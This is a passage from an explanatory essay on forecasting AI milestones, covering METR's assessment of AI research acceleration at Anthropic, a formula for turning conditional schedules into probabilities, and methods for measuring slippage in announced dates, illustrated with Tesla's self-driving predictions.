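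This is a strange way to decide that a milestone has been reached, because the event is a change in what the company believes. It makes sense for a safety policy, though. As Zinner points out, the research behind benchmark scores is already finished by the time the scores show faster progress, so a company that waits for proof will take its precautions late. Those precautions include recording critical development work and using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems.

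For a forecaster, though, the declaration is weak evidence that progress has doubled. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when, so it is hard to see what could prove the declaration wrong.

### What METR could and couldn't publish

Five days before that declaration, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own answer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held around fifteen interviews and went through internal data.

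Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

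Anthropic's threshold is 2, near the middle of the interval. If we treat 1.9 as the median and the interval as a rough range of probabilities, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is at least 2. Eleven weeks of deep access therefore produced a good estimate of the pace but no clear answer on whether it had reached the threshold.

Whether a milestone has been reached can also depend on how much of the acceleration is attributed to AI. METR guessed that AI was behind perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes add up, AI supplied 0.72 of the extra 0.9 and would by itself have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That meets a policy threshold of "a substantial part", but not one that requires AI alone to double the pace.

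People who read the same evidence disagreed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards "not yet".

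That review also revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator. That is 1.5% below 2, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty, so "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

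Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR could still disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. But it could not describe, among other things, forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its declaration. The public therefore has an outside opinion only about the pace so far and has to rely on Anthropic's word about future progress.

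METR is fairly independent, though it disclosed some qualifications. It took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. But it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In a review from May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey behind it was too small and too coarse.

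### Four resolvers compared

| Resolver | Independence | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | None | Complete | Immediate |
| A contract panel | Depends on who appoints it | Whatever the contract grants | Unknown, and only after a declaration |
| An outside evaluator | Partial, since the company controls access and redactions | Deep, but much of it stays private | Weeks or months |
| A public forecasting question | High | Public information only | Fast if the criterion is clear |

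A company can have reasons to announce a milestone too early or too late. OpenAI gained good publicity by announcing the intern, so outsiders should worry that it announced too early. Reaching a safety threshold brings costs and scrutiny, which gives a company a reason to announce late. Anthropic's incentives were more complicated, because a company about to sell shares may want to appear to be making rapid progress and also faces legal trouble if it hides a known risk.

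The evaluator's delay is a real drawback. METR published its view of the July models 113 days after the date in question. If the pace of progress had doubled, Anthropic would have done in that time what used to take more than seven months.

Sites such as Metaculus post public forecasting questions with written criteria, so that people can estimate probabilities before the answer is known. Because the criteria are public and set in advance, these questions avoid most of the problems with the intern milestone. But whoever resolves a question sees only public evidence, which can mislead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. That argument fails once Anthropic's internal models are included.

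Written criteria can also become outdated. In 2020 Metaculus opened a question about "weakly general" AI. One requirement was to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person in conversation. The Loebner contest stopped at about that time, so forecasters were left to argue over its standards.

### A criterion for March 2028

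The best arrangement is probably for forecasters to fix the criterion in public and for an evaluator with access to supply the evidence. For "automated AI researcher by March 2028", the criterion could be that the question resolves "yes" if all seven conditions hold.

1. By 31 March 2028 OpenAI has a working AI system, which may consist of many agents, and gives an outside evaluator access to it. OpenAI does not improve the system after that date for the purposes of the test.
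2. The evaluator then chooses ten open questions in AI research. For each one, three researchers with no financial ties to OpenAI independently estimate that a skilled person would need at least 500 hours, or about three months.
3. The system receives one page of instructions per project, giving the question and the computing budget but no method.
4. People may watch, approve risky steps and stop a run. If anyone suggests an idea, corrects a mistake or chooses between results, that project fails.
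5. A project succeeds if at least two of three outside experts judge that the system has answered the question, and a separate team reproduces the main result. A well-supported negative answer counts.
6. At least eight of the ten projects succeed.
7. By 31 December 2028 the evaluator publishes the questions, the verdicts and a log of every human message to the system. Otherwise the question resolves "no", with the note "not shown".

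The pass mark of eight out of ten comes from simple probability. A system that succeeds at half of such projects would reach it only about 5% of the time, while one that succeeds at nine in ten would reach it about 93% of the time. With a pass mark of six, the weaker system would pass 38% of the time.

The questions have to be new because existing benchmarks are becoming less useful. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. In a follow-up on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that such capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

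Of the conditions, OpenAI could most fairly dispute the fourth, because it now describes the researcher as working under human supervision, and supervisors correct mistakes. A forecaster who accepts this objection could allow, for example, one correction per 100 hours of estimated human work, or five per project. The exact number matters less than recording it before the results are in.

With 24 hours in place of 500, this criterion would have resolved "no" for the intern, with the note "not shown". OpenAI published no logs or outside estimates of difficulty, and its tasks came from its own researchers. A simpler question, whether OpenAI would *announce* an intern by the end of September 2026, would have resolved "yes" on the 6th. It makes sense to ask both questions about March 2028 and to give the announcement a higher probability.

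## Turning a conditional schedule into a probability

Suppose a company promises to release a product within a year of a breakthrough. Someone planning around the release needs to know how likely the product is to be out by a particular date. The promise alone isn't enough to work that out, because the breakthrough could come late or never, and the release could take longer than a year even after an early breakthrough.

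### The deployment formula

Call the year of the breakthrough B, the deployment lag in calendar years L, and the year of deployment D, so that D = B + L. If the breakthrough comes in year t, the product meets a deadline T only if the lag is no longer than T − t. The breakthrough can't first come in two different years, so the chances for the separate years add up:

P(D ≤ T) = sum over all t ≤ T of P(B = t) × P(L ≤ T − t given B = t)

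The probability of meeting the deadline is a sum over the years in which the breakthrough could come. Each year contributes the chance that the breakthrough comes then, multiplied by the chance that the rest of the schedule finishes before the deadline.

Suppose the breakthrough comes in 2027 with probability 0.20, in 2028 with 0.25, in 2029 with 0.15, and later or never with 0.40. Deployment follows in the same year with probability 0.3, one year later with 0.4, two years later with 0.2, and more than two years later with 0.1. The lag is therefore at most one year with probability 0.7 and at most two years with probability 0.9.

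| Breakthrough | Chance | Lag fits by end of 2028 | Product | Lag fits by end of 2029 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.20 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 2028 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| 2029 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Later or never | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | **0.215** | | **0.40** |

A reader who hears only "within a year of the breakthrough" would put the chance of a release by the end of 2028 at 0.70, more than three times the real chance. The 0.70 is correct once the breakthrough has been made. Even if every release came in the same year as the breakthrough, the 2028 chance would rise only to 0.45, so most of the doubt is about whether the breakthrough will come in time.

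The example uses the same lag for every year, but the formula also works with lags that vary. A later breakthrough might face stricter rules, or regulators who have had time to prepare. Forecasters can ask people for these conditional probabilities directly. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to estimate the chance that AI progress would more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Participants could answer without believing that AI would reach that level by then.

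Adding two median forecasts instead of computing the sum can give a date that has less than a 50% chance. At one point in 2026, the combined forecast on Metaculus had the first "weakly general" AI arriving on 3 September 2027 and the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months later, which adds up to early January 2030. But the ranges were wide, from September 2026 to November 2029 for the first event and from 8 to 117 months for the gap. If we draw smooth curves through those figures and apply the formula, the chance of superintelligent AI by January 2030 is only a little over a third. A long delay at either stage, such as a ten-year gap or a first system that arrives in 2031, is enough to miss the date, however quickly the other stage goes.

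### More conditions

A release may also need funding and a safety result. If the conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply. With a 0.8 chance of funding and a 0.7 chance of the safety result, the 0.40 for the end of 2029 becomes 0.40 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.22. If the lag estimate already allows for an obstacle, such as slow regulators, a separate factor for that obstacle counts it twice.

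Conditions are often not independent, because one cause affects several of them. Say a company needs both chips and talented researchers, and has a 0.5 chance of raising the money for them. Its chance of getting each one is 0.9 if it raises the money and 0.3 if it doesn't. Each then has a 0.6 chance overall, and multiplying these gives 0.36, but the true chance of getting both is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.45. It is higher because a company that has the chips has probably raised the money, so its chance of also getting the researchers is 0.75 rather than 0.6.

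The error grows as conditions are added. If the company also needs power and buildings on the same terms, multiplying gives 0.13, but the true figure is 0.33. A sceptic can make almost any project look hopeless by listing enough conditions and multiplying their probabilities. But if the budget is fixed, money spent on chips can't be spent on researchers, so the chance of getting enough of both may be lower than the product of their separate probabilities.

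A shared cause lowers the chance that at least one company succeeds. If three companies each have an independent 30% chance, the chance of at least one success is 66%. If they all depend on the same untested idea, and succeed or fail together, that chance is 30%.

### When nothing happens

If 2027 ends without a breakthrough, the 0.20 for that year drops to zero. Dividing the other probabilities by the remaining 0.80 gives 0.3125 for 2028, 0.1875 for 2029 and 0.50 for later or never. The chance of deployment by the end of 2028 falls from 0.215 to 0.094, and the chance by the end of 2029 falls from 0.40 to 0.275.

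That calculation assumes the forecaster knows there was no breakthrough. Outsiders often know only that no product has appeared, which is much weaker evidence because the chance of a 2027 release in the example was only 6%. Their 2029 figure falls from 0.40 to (0.40 − 0.06) / 0.94, or 0.36. They should also allow a 15% chance that the breakthrough has already happened inside the company.

A year with little progress can leave a forecaster less certain about when a milestone will be reached, because if the milestone looks further off, the uncertainty spreads over more years. A writer at AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, made this point when a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the group's estimates.

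Missed interim milestones are better evidence against a timeline than the passage of time alone. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", which would match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. The company gave few interim checkpoints, so Ryan Greenblatt proposed some in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in November 2025. Working back from March 2027, he reasoned that AI should make Anthropic's research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost 3 times by June and 5 times by September. By December it should do virtually all of their work. Greenblatt expected a speedup of only about 1.75 times by the end of 2026 and gave Anthropic's prediction a 6% chance. He also wrote in advance that he would raise that probability to perhaps 15% if progress in June looked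 like the faster schedule.

The evidence from 2026 falls between the two schedules and suggests that Greenblatt's forecast was too slow. An internal Anthropic survey in April put the coding speed-up at 4 times, according to a mid-2026 update from AI Futures Project. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the update's writers, thought 2 was more realistic because staff probably overestimate. The update also cites Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 times for AI research labour as a whole, so the speed-up had nearly reached his December figure months early. He had also guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only 70%. METR's November 2026 figures imply that AI contributed about that much at Anthropic.

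Anthropic's schedule still looks too fast. As of September, OpenAI's agents needed frequent human help and were far from doing an engineer's whole job. Anthropic's unreleased models could be better, though, and Greenblatt would not call the prediction false until July 2027.

### What an announcement is worth

An announced date is itself evidence, and its strength depends on how readily the company would have announced the same date if it were going to miss it. Odds make the calculation easy:

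odds after = odds before × P(announcement if on time) / P(announcement if late)

The *likelihood ratio* is the chance that the company would announce a date it was going to meet, divided by the chance that it would announce the same date if it wasn't going to meet it. The 0.40 chance of deployment by the end of 2029 is odds of 2 to 3. If the two chances of an announcement are 80% and 50%, the ratio is 1.6, and multiplying the odds by it raises the probability to 0.52. If they are 90% and 85%, because the company announces ambitious dates either way, the probability rises only to 0.41.

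The ratio should usually be above 1, since companies see training runs and internal tests that outsiders don't. But it has to be very large to make an unlikely date probable. Someone who starts at 6%, as Greenblatt might have, would need a ratio of about 16 to reach 50%.

Spending on data centres is harder to fake than confidence, but it often isn't independent evidence for a company's date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the firms that invest the most are often the ones that make the most aggressive claims, so the forecasts and the capital reinforce each other. Firms may also spend because they fear a rival getting there first. A reader who updates on the announcement and then again on the spending may be counting one belief twice.

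Announcing a timeline can also affect whether it is met. Moore's Law began as an observation about chips, and the industry then planned around it until it became, in Gordon Moore's words, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". If a company's announced date attracts money and staff, they may help the company meet it.

### Where the breakthrough probabilities come from

The formula's result is only as reliable as the probabilities used for the breakthrough. A review by Sarma and colleagues for the think tank RAND covers the main ways to estimate them. Language models drafted most of the review, and people checked it. It gives "specific timeline predictions" its lowest rating for robustness and the trend toward earlier dates its highest, because surveys, prediction markets and models have all moved that way.

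**Trend extrapolation.** METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI agents can complete with 50% success. From 2019 to 2025, that length doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from five hours to 500 in about 47 months. A forecaster can turn this into a distribution by varying the doubling time and the threshold. The required success rate also matters. Greenblatt's extrapolation to the end of 2026 gave tasks of 16 hours at 50% success but only 3 hours at 80%. At seven months per doubling, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays reaching any threshold by about 17 months.

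Sarma and colleagues object that extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) found that the data behind the trends are also sparse. His audit covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Public estimates of training compute exist for 43 of them and METR task lengths for 26, but only seven have both. Any estimate of how much computing power a capability requires must therefore be fitted to seven data points, which aren't a representative sample.

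METR's test has also changed. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions and found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. A seven-month doubling time on the old test would be 5.8 months on the new one, and a hundredfold rise would take 39 months instead of 47. Someone who combined old and new scores could mistake the change of test for faster progress. The interval around the 1.2 estimate runs from 1.02 to 1.39, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

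METR's programme also supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in Costa's record, or 73%. Costa picked the 62 systems by hand, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field. Still, 52 results from one set of tasks can share the same error. The concentration also weakens RAND's point about agreement between methods, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers may all be looking at the same METR chart.

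**Surveys** can produce a whole distribution. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues collected three points on a probability curve from each of 352 machine learning researchers, fitted a curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. The result was a 10% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 9 years, and a 50% chance within 45 years.

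Other respondents got a logically similar question about automating every occupation, and their 50% point was 122 years away. Answers also differed depending on whether the question asked for the probability by a given year or the year for a given probability. Grace and colleagues had no good reason to prefer either framing, so they averaged the results from both.

The answers for the job of AI researcher are hard to take seriously now. The median was 80 years among people who had studied in Europe and 124 among those who had studied in North America. Even the shorter median points to 2096, while OpenAI's target is 2028. According to the RAND review, the median date for human-level AI later moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Surveys are probably more useful for showing how widely informed people disagree than for supplying a date.

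**Aggregated forecasts.** Metaculus's combined forecasts update faster than surveys. The median for its general AI question moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026, and stood at November 2030 later that year. Readers can take a probability distribution directly from the forecast, whose middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. But a platform has to choose a target that someone can check, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes the forecast dates earlier, since a narrower target is easier to reach. Betting markets on distant events also tie up people's money for years, and a rich participant can move prices when few people trade. A good record on questions that resolve within months may not carry over to longer-range questions.

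**Scenario models.** AI Futures Project forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its simplest model takes the speed-up AI gives engineers, subtracts 1, and assumes the remainder keeps doubling. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about spring 2028.

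The date depends heavily on the inputs. Anthropic's staff surveys imply a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which shortens the wait to 15 months. If the speed-up today is only 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considers plausible, the wait is almost four years. His median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

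The group's full model can also set the date from task lengths or from company revenue, and all three methods gave similar answers. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. Only a slight increase seems right, because the same people chose the inputs and ran all three through the same model. The writers admit that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

They also adjust the output by hand. Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unforeseen problems. These forecasts all assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who thinks governments or companies might slow it down has to adjust the probability for that. For example, if there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would halve Halstead's 60%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 51%.

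Costa leaves room for dated forecasts, but he asks that they specify the exact target, the version of the test, and the model's setup and computing budget. He also asks for the data that link progress to the target, an account of how far the sources depend on one another, and a check against past outcomes under rules fixed beforehand. OpenAI provided almost none of this with its March 2028 date.

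### Is an announced date a median?

If a company gives no probability, the reader has to guess which percentile its date represents. Musk has been unusually clear about this, telling the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that he generally aims for a deadline at the "50th percentile", which means "it'll be late half the time". He wants aggressive deadlines because work expands to fill the time available.

Even a manager who sets honest medians can set too early a date for the whole project. Suppose a product needs five parts, all due on the same day, and each has an independent 50% chance of being ready by then. The chance that all five are ready is about 3%. Delays with a common cause would raise that figure, but it would still usually be below 50%. A date based on the medians of parallel parts is therefore an early percentile of the project's possible finish dates.

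Anthropic has described powerful AI by early 2027 sometimes as likely and sometimes as only possible. Greenblatt notes that "we expect" it by then sounds like a probability above 50%. But in the essay Anthropic cited as its source, Amodei had written only that it "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. In its formal submission to the government, Anthropic also used "could", but added that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which Greenblatt reads as a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029. For early 2027, he settled on a reading of about 50% but considered 25% possible.

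A date can also be a *mode*, the single most likely year. In the worked example, the breakthrough's mode is 2028, with a probability of 0.25, but its median is in 2029 because the total probability by the end of 2028 is only 0.45. The same distinction matters for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress by Kokotajlo and colleagues. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication it was closer to the group's modal year, and their medians were later. Many readers still took 2027 for the median, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* later gave the two kinds of date separately.

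The choice matters for OpenAI's March 2028 target. Assume for simplicity that the chance of success was the same in every month after the announcement in October 2025. If March 2028 was OpenAI's median, there was a 75% chance of success by the middle of 2030. If the chance of success by March 2028 was only 25%, the median was around August 2031. A goal like this one seems more likely than a forecast to be set at an early percentile, but a reader who doesn't know the company's past hit rate should run the formula both ways and report the range.

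## How slippage is measured

To judge whether a company's dates are medians or early estimates, a reader has to check how its past dates turned out. Tesla has an unusually long record because Musk has been giving dates for self-driving cars since 2013. In the formulas below, A is the day of the announcement, P is the last day that would meet the promise, and F is the day the company delivered what it promised.

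| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | F − P | Ignores how long the original promise was |
| Duration ratio | (F − A) / (P − A) | Explodes when the promise was short |
| Slip rate | (P₂ − P₁) / (A₂ − A₁) | Needs two statements about the same milestone |
| Scope shortfall | 1 − delivered / promised | Needs a quantity that someone can count |

### Delay and duration ratio

On 22 April 2019 Musk promised more than a million robotaxis "next year", which gave Tesla until 31 December 2020. Tesla began paid rides on 22 June 2025 in Austin, with about ten cars and a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. That is a delay of 54 months. The wait was 6.2 years instead of the promised 1.7, a ratio of about 3.6.

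Both numbers depend on what counts as arrival. Tesla began giving some rides without a monitor in the car in January 2026, but the whole Austin fleet didn't seem to be running that way until August (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

| What counts as arrival | Date | Delay in months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rides with a safety monitor | June 2025 | 54 | 3.6 |
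| Some paid rides with no monitor in the car | January 2026 | 61 | 4.0 |
| No monitors anywhere in the Austin fleet | August 2026 | 68 | 4.3 |
| A million robotaxis | Not by 5 December 2026 | At least 71 | At least 4.5 |

The promised date is uncertain too. At the same event, Musk also said "maybe a year and three months", which would be July 2020. With that date, the ratio for the June 2025 launch rises from 3.6 to 4.9.

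Two misses can also rank in opposite orders by delay and by ratio. In April 2019 Musk hoped to launch Tesla's car insurance in about a month, and it took four. The insurance was three months late and the robotaxis were four and a half years late, but the insurance has the worse ratio, at 4.2. A ratio is useful for adjusting the timeline of a new promise of similar length, but it means little for promises of a few weeks, where an ordinary problem can double the wait.

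### Slip rate and milestone trend charts

Unlike a final delay or ratio, the slip rate can be calculated before the promised technology arrives, because it compares one promise with the next. In December 2015, Musk expected "complete autonomy" in about two years. In July 2023, he expected full self-driving "later this year". The target date had moved 6.0 years later over 7.6 years, a slip rate of 0.80.

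The *horizon*, the time between a statement and its promised date, had meanwhile shrunk from 2 years to five and a half months. It shrinks by 1 minus the slip rate for each year that passes, so a forecaster can work out when it would reach zero:

zero date = date of last statement + remaining horizon / (1 − slip rate)

Here that gives October 2025, which falls between Tesla's first rides with a monitor in the car and its first rides without one. The match is mostly luck, as other choices of statements will show.

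Project managers plot the same information on a milestone trend chart, which O'Reilly's *How to Monitor and Control a TPM Project*, a textbook chapter, teaches as a way to spot trends in progress. The horizontal axis shows the date of each status report, and the vertical axis shows the finish date given in that report. The two dates are equal along a diagonal line across the chart, so a milestone is due when its plotted line reaches the diagonal. If the finish date never changes, the plotted line stays flat and meets the diagonal on that date. Planview's *OUT35*, a guide to one company's planning software, describes a program that normally records each milestone's date once a week and stops drawing the line once the milestone has an actual date.

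The gradient of the line is the slip rate. According to *Diagonal vs Vertical Y-Axis Wigglecharts*, a project with a gradient of 1 is slipping a week every week, and its line runs parallel to the diagonal. A gradient above 1 means the finish is moving away, and a negative gradient means the team has brought the date forward.

A demonstration chart from project-open, a free planning tool, has a phase called "Generate concepts". On 22 October the plan was to finish it on 5 November, and on 22 December someone moved the date to 4 February. The finish date therefore slipped 91 days in 61 days, a rate of about 1.5 days per day. The old date had passed 47 days before anyone changed it.

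microTOOL's *What is a Milestone Trend Analysis?* uses the term "watermelon reporting", green on the outside and red on the inside, for a date that holds steady and then jumps just before it falls due. The team has either hidden its problems or stayed too optimistic until it couldn't ignore them. Musk's self-driving dates from 2019 to 2023 look a bit like this. They form a staircase because "this year" ends on the same day whether he says it in January or July, so the date stays fixed within each year and then jumps by twelve months.

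### Which statements count as the same milestone

The slip rate of 0.80 comes from only two of Musk's statements. Between October 2015 and July 2023 he made at least twelve dated predictions that Teslas would drive themselves completely or drive better than people. Fitting a straight line to all twelve by least squares gives a rate of 0.74. The table shows the rates that result from other choices.

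| Statements counted as one milestone | Number | Slip rate | Zero date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 and July 2023 only | 2 | 0.80 | October 2025 |
| Full self-driving, October 2015 to July 2023 | 12 | 0.74 | Spring 2025 |
| Those twelve and one from October 2014 | 13 | 0.47 | Mid-2024 |
| Only those from February 2019 to July 2023 | 6 | 0.94 | Early 2031 |
| The twelve and five more, up to December 2026 | 17 | 0.86 | 2034 |
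| A coast-to-coast drive, October 2016 to May 2019 | 4 | 0.82 | Early 2023 |

The October 2014 statement weakens the estimate most. In it, Musk said that by 2023 people would be able to get into a car, go to sleep and wake up at their destination. Nine years later he was still predicting full self-driving for 2023, so the slip rate between those two statements is zero. The 2014 forecast was also too early, but if the rides of January 2026 count as arrival, its duration ratio is only 1.2. His forecasts became much less accurate when he started to predict arrival in "two years" and then "this year".

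An analyst could reasonably leave out the 2014 statement, since Musk made it before Tesla had released Autopilot, its first driver-assistance system. But this decision moves the rate from 0.74 to 0.47, so the analyst should make it before seeing the result.

A company can also keep its dates by shrinking the milestone, which improves its slip rate without bringing the original goal any nearer. Four of the five later statements are narrower than the older ones. In October 2024 Musk expected unsupervised driving in Texas and California the next year. In April 2025 he expected it in "many cities", in July 2025 in "certain geographies", and in January 2026 in a quarter to half of the country. Only the December 2026 claim, about everywhere on Earth, is as broad as the older ones.

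The coast-to-coast drive avoids most of this. Musk described roughly the same test each time, a Tesla that would cross the United States with nobody touching the controls. He gave deadlines of December 2017 (twice), August 2018 and December 2019, and missed them all. The rate of 0.82 is based on only four statements, but it is the cleanest in the table.

Promising something "by the end of the year" also adds noise. Musk predicted in both May and July 2023 that full autonomy would arrive by the end of that year, so the slip rate between those statements is zero. Between July 2020 and January 2021, his deadline moved from the end of one year to the end of the next, giving a rate of 1.8. Someone who makes this promise every year has a long-run rate of exactly 1.0, but the horizon depends on the month in which they make it. Pairing the December 2015 statement with the one from May 2023 instead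 of July moves the zero date from October 2025 to autumn 2026, although both 2023 statements gave the same deadline for full autonomy.

Zero dates are unstable because the formula divides by 1 minus the slip rate. When the rate is near 1, a small change in it moves the zero date by years, so one speaker's record can yield anything from 2024 to 2034. The slip rate itself varies less, lying between 0.74 and 0.94 for every choice in the table except the one with the 2014 forecast. At those rates, a year of waiting brought the promised date only about one to three months closer.

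### Factories, products and breakthroughs

Musk's self-driving dates would be less informative if he missed every kind of date in the same way. Hudson Labs (2026), an investment-research company, has listed 151 predictions that he made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026 and marked whether each came true by its deadline. A prediction that came true late counts as a "no". Of the first 47 predictions, which run to January 2022, 36 are marked "no" and 8 are marked "yes". Nobody could verify one of the others, and the remaining two aren't due yet.

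Grouping the predictions by what had to happen is more informative than the total. Sixteen were dates for a factory, a product or an event, and eleven were about self-driving or robotaxis.

| Predictions, February 2019 to January 2022 | Number | On time | Late | Still unmet in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories, products and events | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| Self-driving and robotaxis | 11 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

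Everything in the first group eventually happened. Tesla's Shanghai factory was producing cars in volume by the end of 2019, as Musk had said, and Model Y production began months before its deadline. The eleven late arrivals ranged from the refreshed Model S, which missed its month by ten days, to the Cybertruck, which was 23 months late. The median delay was 145 days, or just under five months, and the median duration ratio was 1.7. Three of the eleven rows are about a single event, Tesla's Battery Day, so they provide less evidence than three separate events would.

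The only success in the self-driving group was the release of a limited test version of the software on 20 October 2020. Musk had announced it eight days earlier, when the software presumably already existed. Hudson Labs gives an arrival date for one of the ten misses. It matches a prediction of robotaxis in some markets in 2021 to the June 2025 launch, which is generous because those cars still had safety monitors.

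The remaining seventeen predictions that can be scored were mostly about sales, output and prices, and only two came true. One of the failures, a fully autonomous car for $25,000 by September 2023, could also have gone in the self-driving group, which would make that group's record slightly worse.

Musk was too optimistic about nearly everything, but he made different kinds of errors. A reader could expect a factory to open and ask how late it would be. For self-driving, several years of deadlines passed without anything that met them, so there was no typical delay to learn from. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because these 47 predictions end three years before the robotaxi service began. Tesla has kept some self-driving dates since then. In June 2025, for example, Musk said a new car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home on the 28th, and Tesla managed it on time.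 But the trip was about 15 miles, and he named the date only weeks before.

### Promises that are still open

The nine unmet predictions have no arrival date, but leaving them out of an average removes the worst cases and makes the company look faster than it is.

Tesla's robotaxi expansion is a small example. In January 2026 the company said it would launch in seven more cities by the end of June. Dallas and Houston opened in April. Miami followed on 3 July, three days late, and Orlando and Tampa on 21 July, three weeks late. Phoenix and Las Vegas had not opened by 5 December, 158 days after the deadline. Counting the two early launches as zero days late, the five cities that opened were an average of 9 days late, with a median of 3. Including the other two at 158 days each raises the average to at least 52 days and the median to 21.

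Statisticians call such unfinished cases *censored*, meaning that the delay is longer than some known length but nobody knows by how much. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, was built for them. Its standard tool, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, tracks the share of promises still unmet as time passes after the deadline. Every time a promise comes true, the analyst multiplies the running share by

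1 − (promises met at that moment) / (promises still open and under observation)

Hudson Labs assessed the ten self-driving misses on 16 July 2026. The robotaxis promised for some markets in 2021 arrived 42 months late. All ten promises were open until that point, so the share unmet falls to 0.9. Another prediction, that the software would be more reliable than a human driver in 2021, was only 54 months overdue in July 2026. It leaves the count at 54 months because nobody can know yet whether it will still be open at 61. If the unmonitored rides of January 2026 fulfil Musk's April 2020 tweet, which promised robotaxi "functionality" for that year, they came 61 months late. Eight promises were still under observation at that point, so the share unmet becomes 0.9 × 7/8, or 0.79.

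More than three quarters of these promises were therefore still unmet five years after their deadlines. An analyst who averaged only the two that came true would get a typical delay of 51 months. The true median is at least 66 months and may turn out to be much longer. All ten promises concern much the same software, though, so they behave more like one long delay than ten separate ones.

The method also assumes that cases don't leave the count *because* they are going badly. Companies break that assumption when they stop giving dates for struggling projects. Electrek's *Tesla seems to say Robotaxi launch will be pushed back* compares two investor letters and shows that in April 2026, with about two months of the half-year left, Tesla changed the label on the five cities it had not yet opened from "1H 2026" to "preparations underway". Anyone who accepted the new label as a fresh start would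 have had no missed deadlines to record. It is safer to keep counting from the original date until the company delivers what it promised.

### When something smaller arrives on the date

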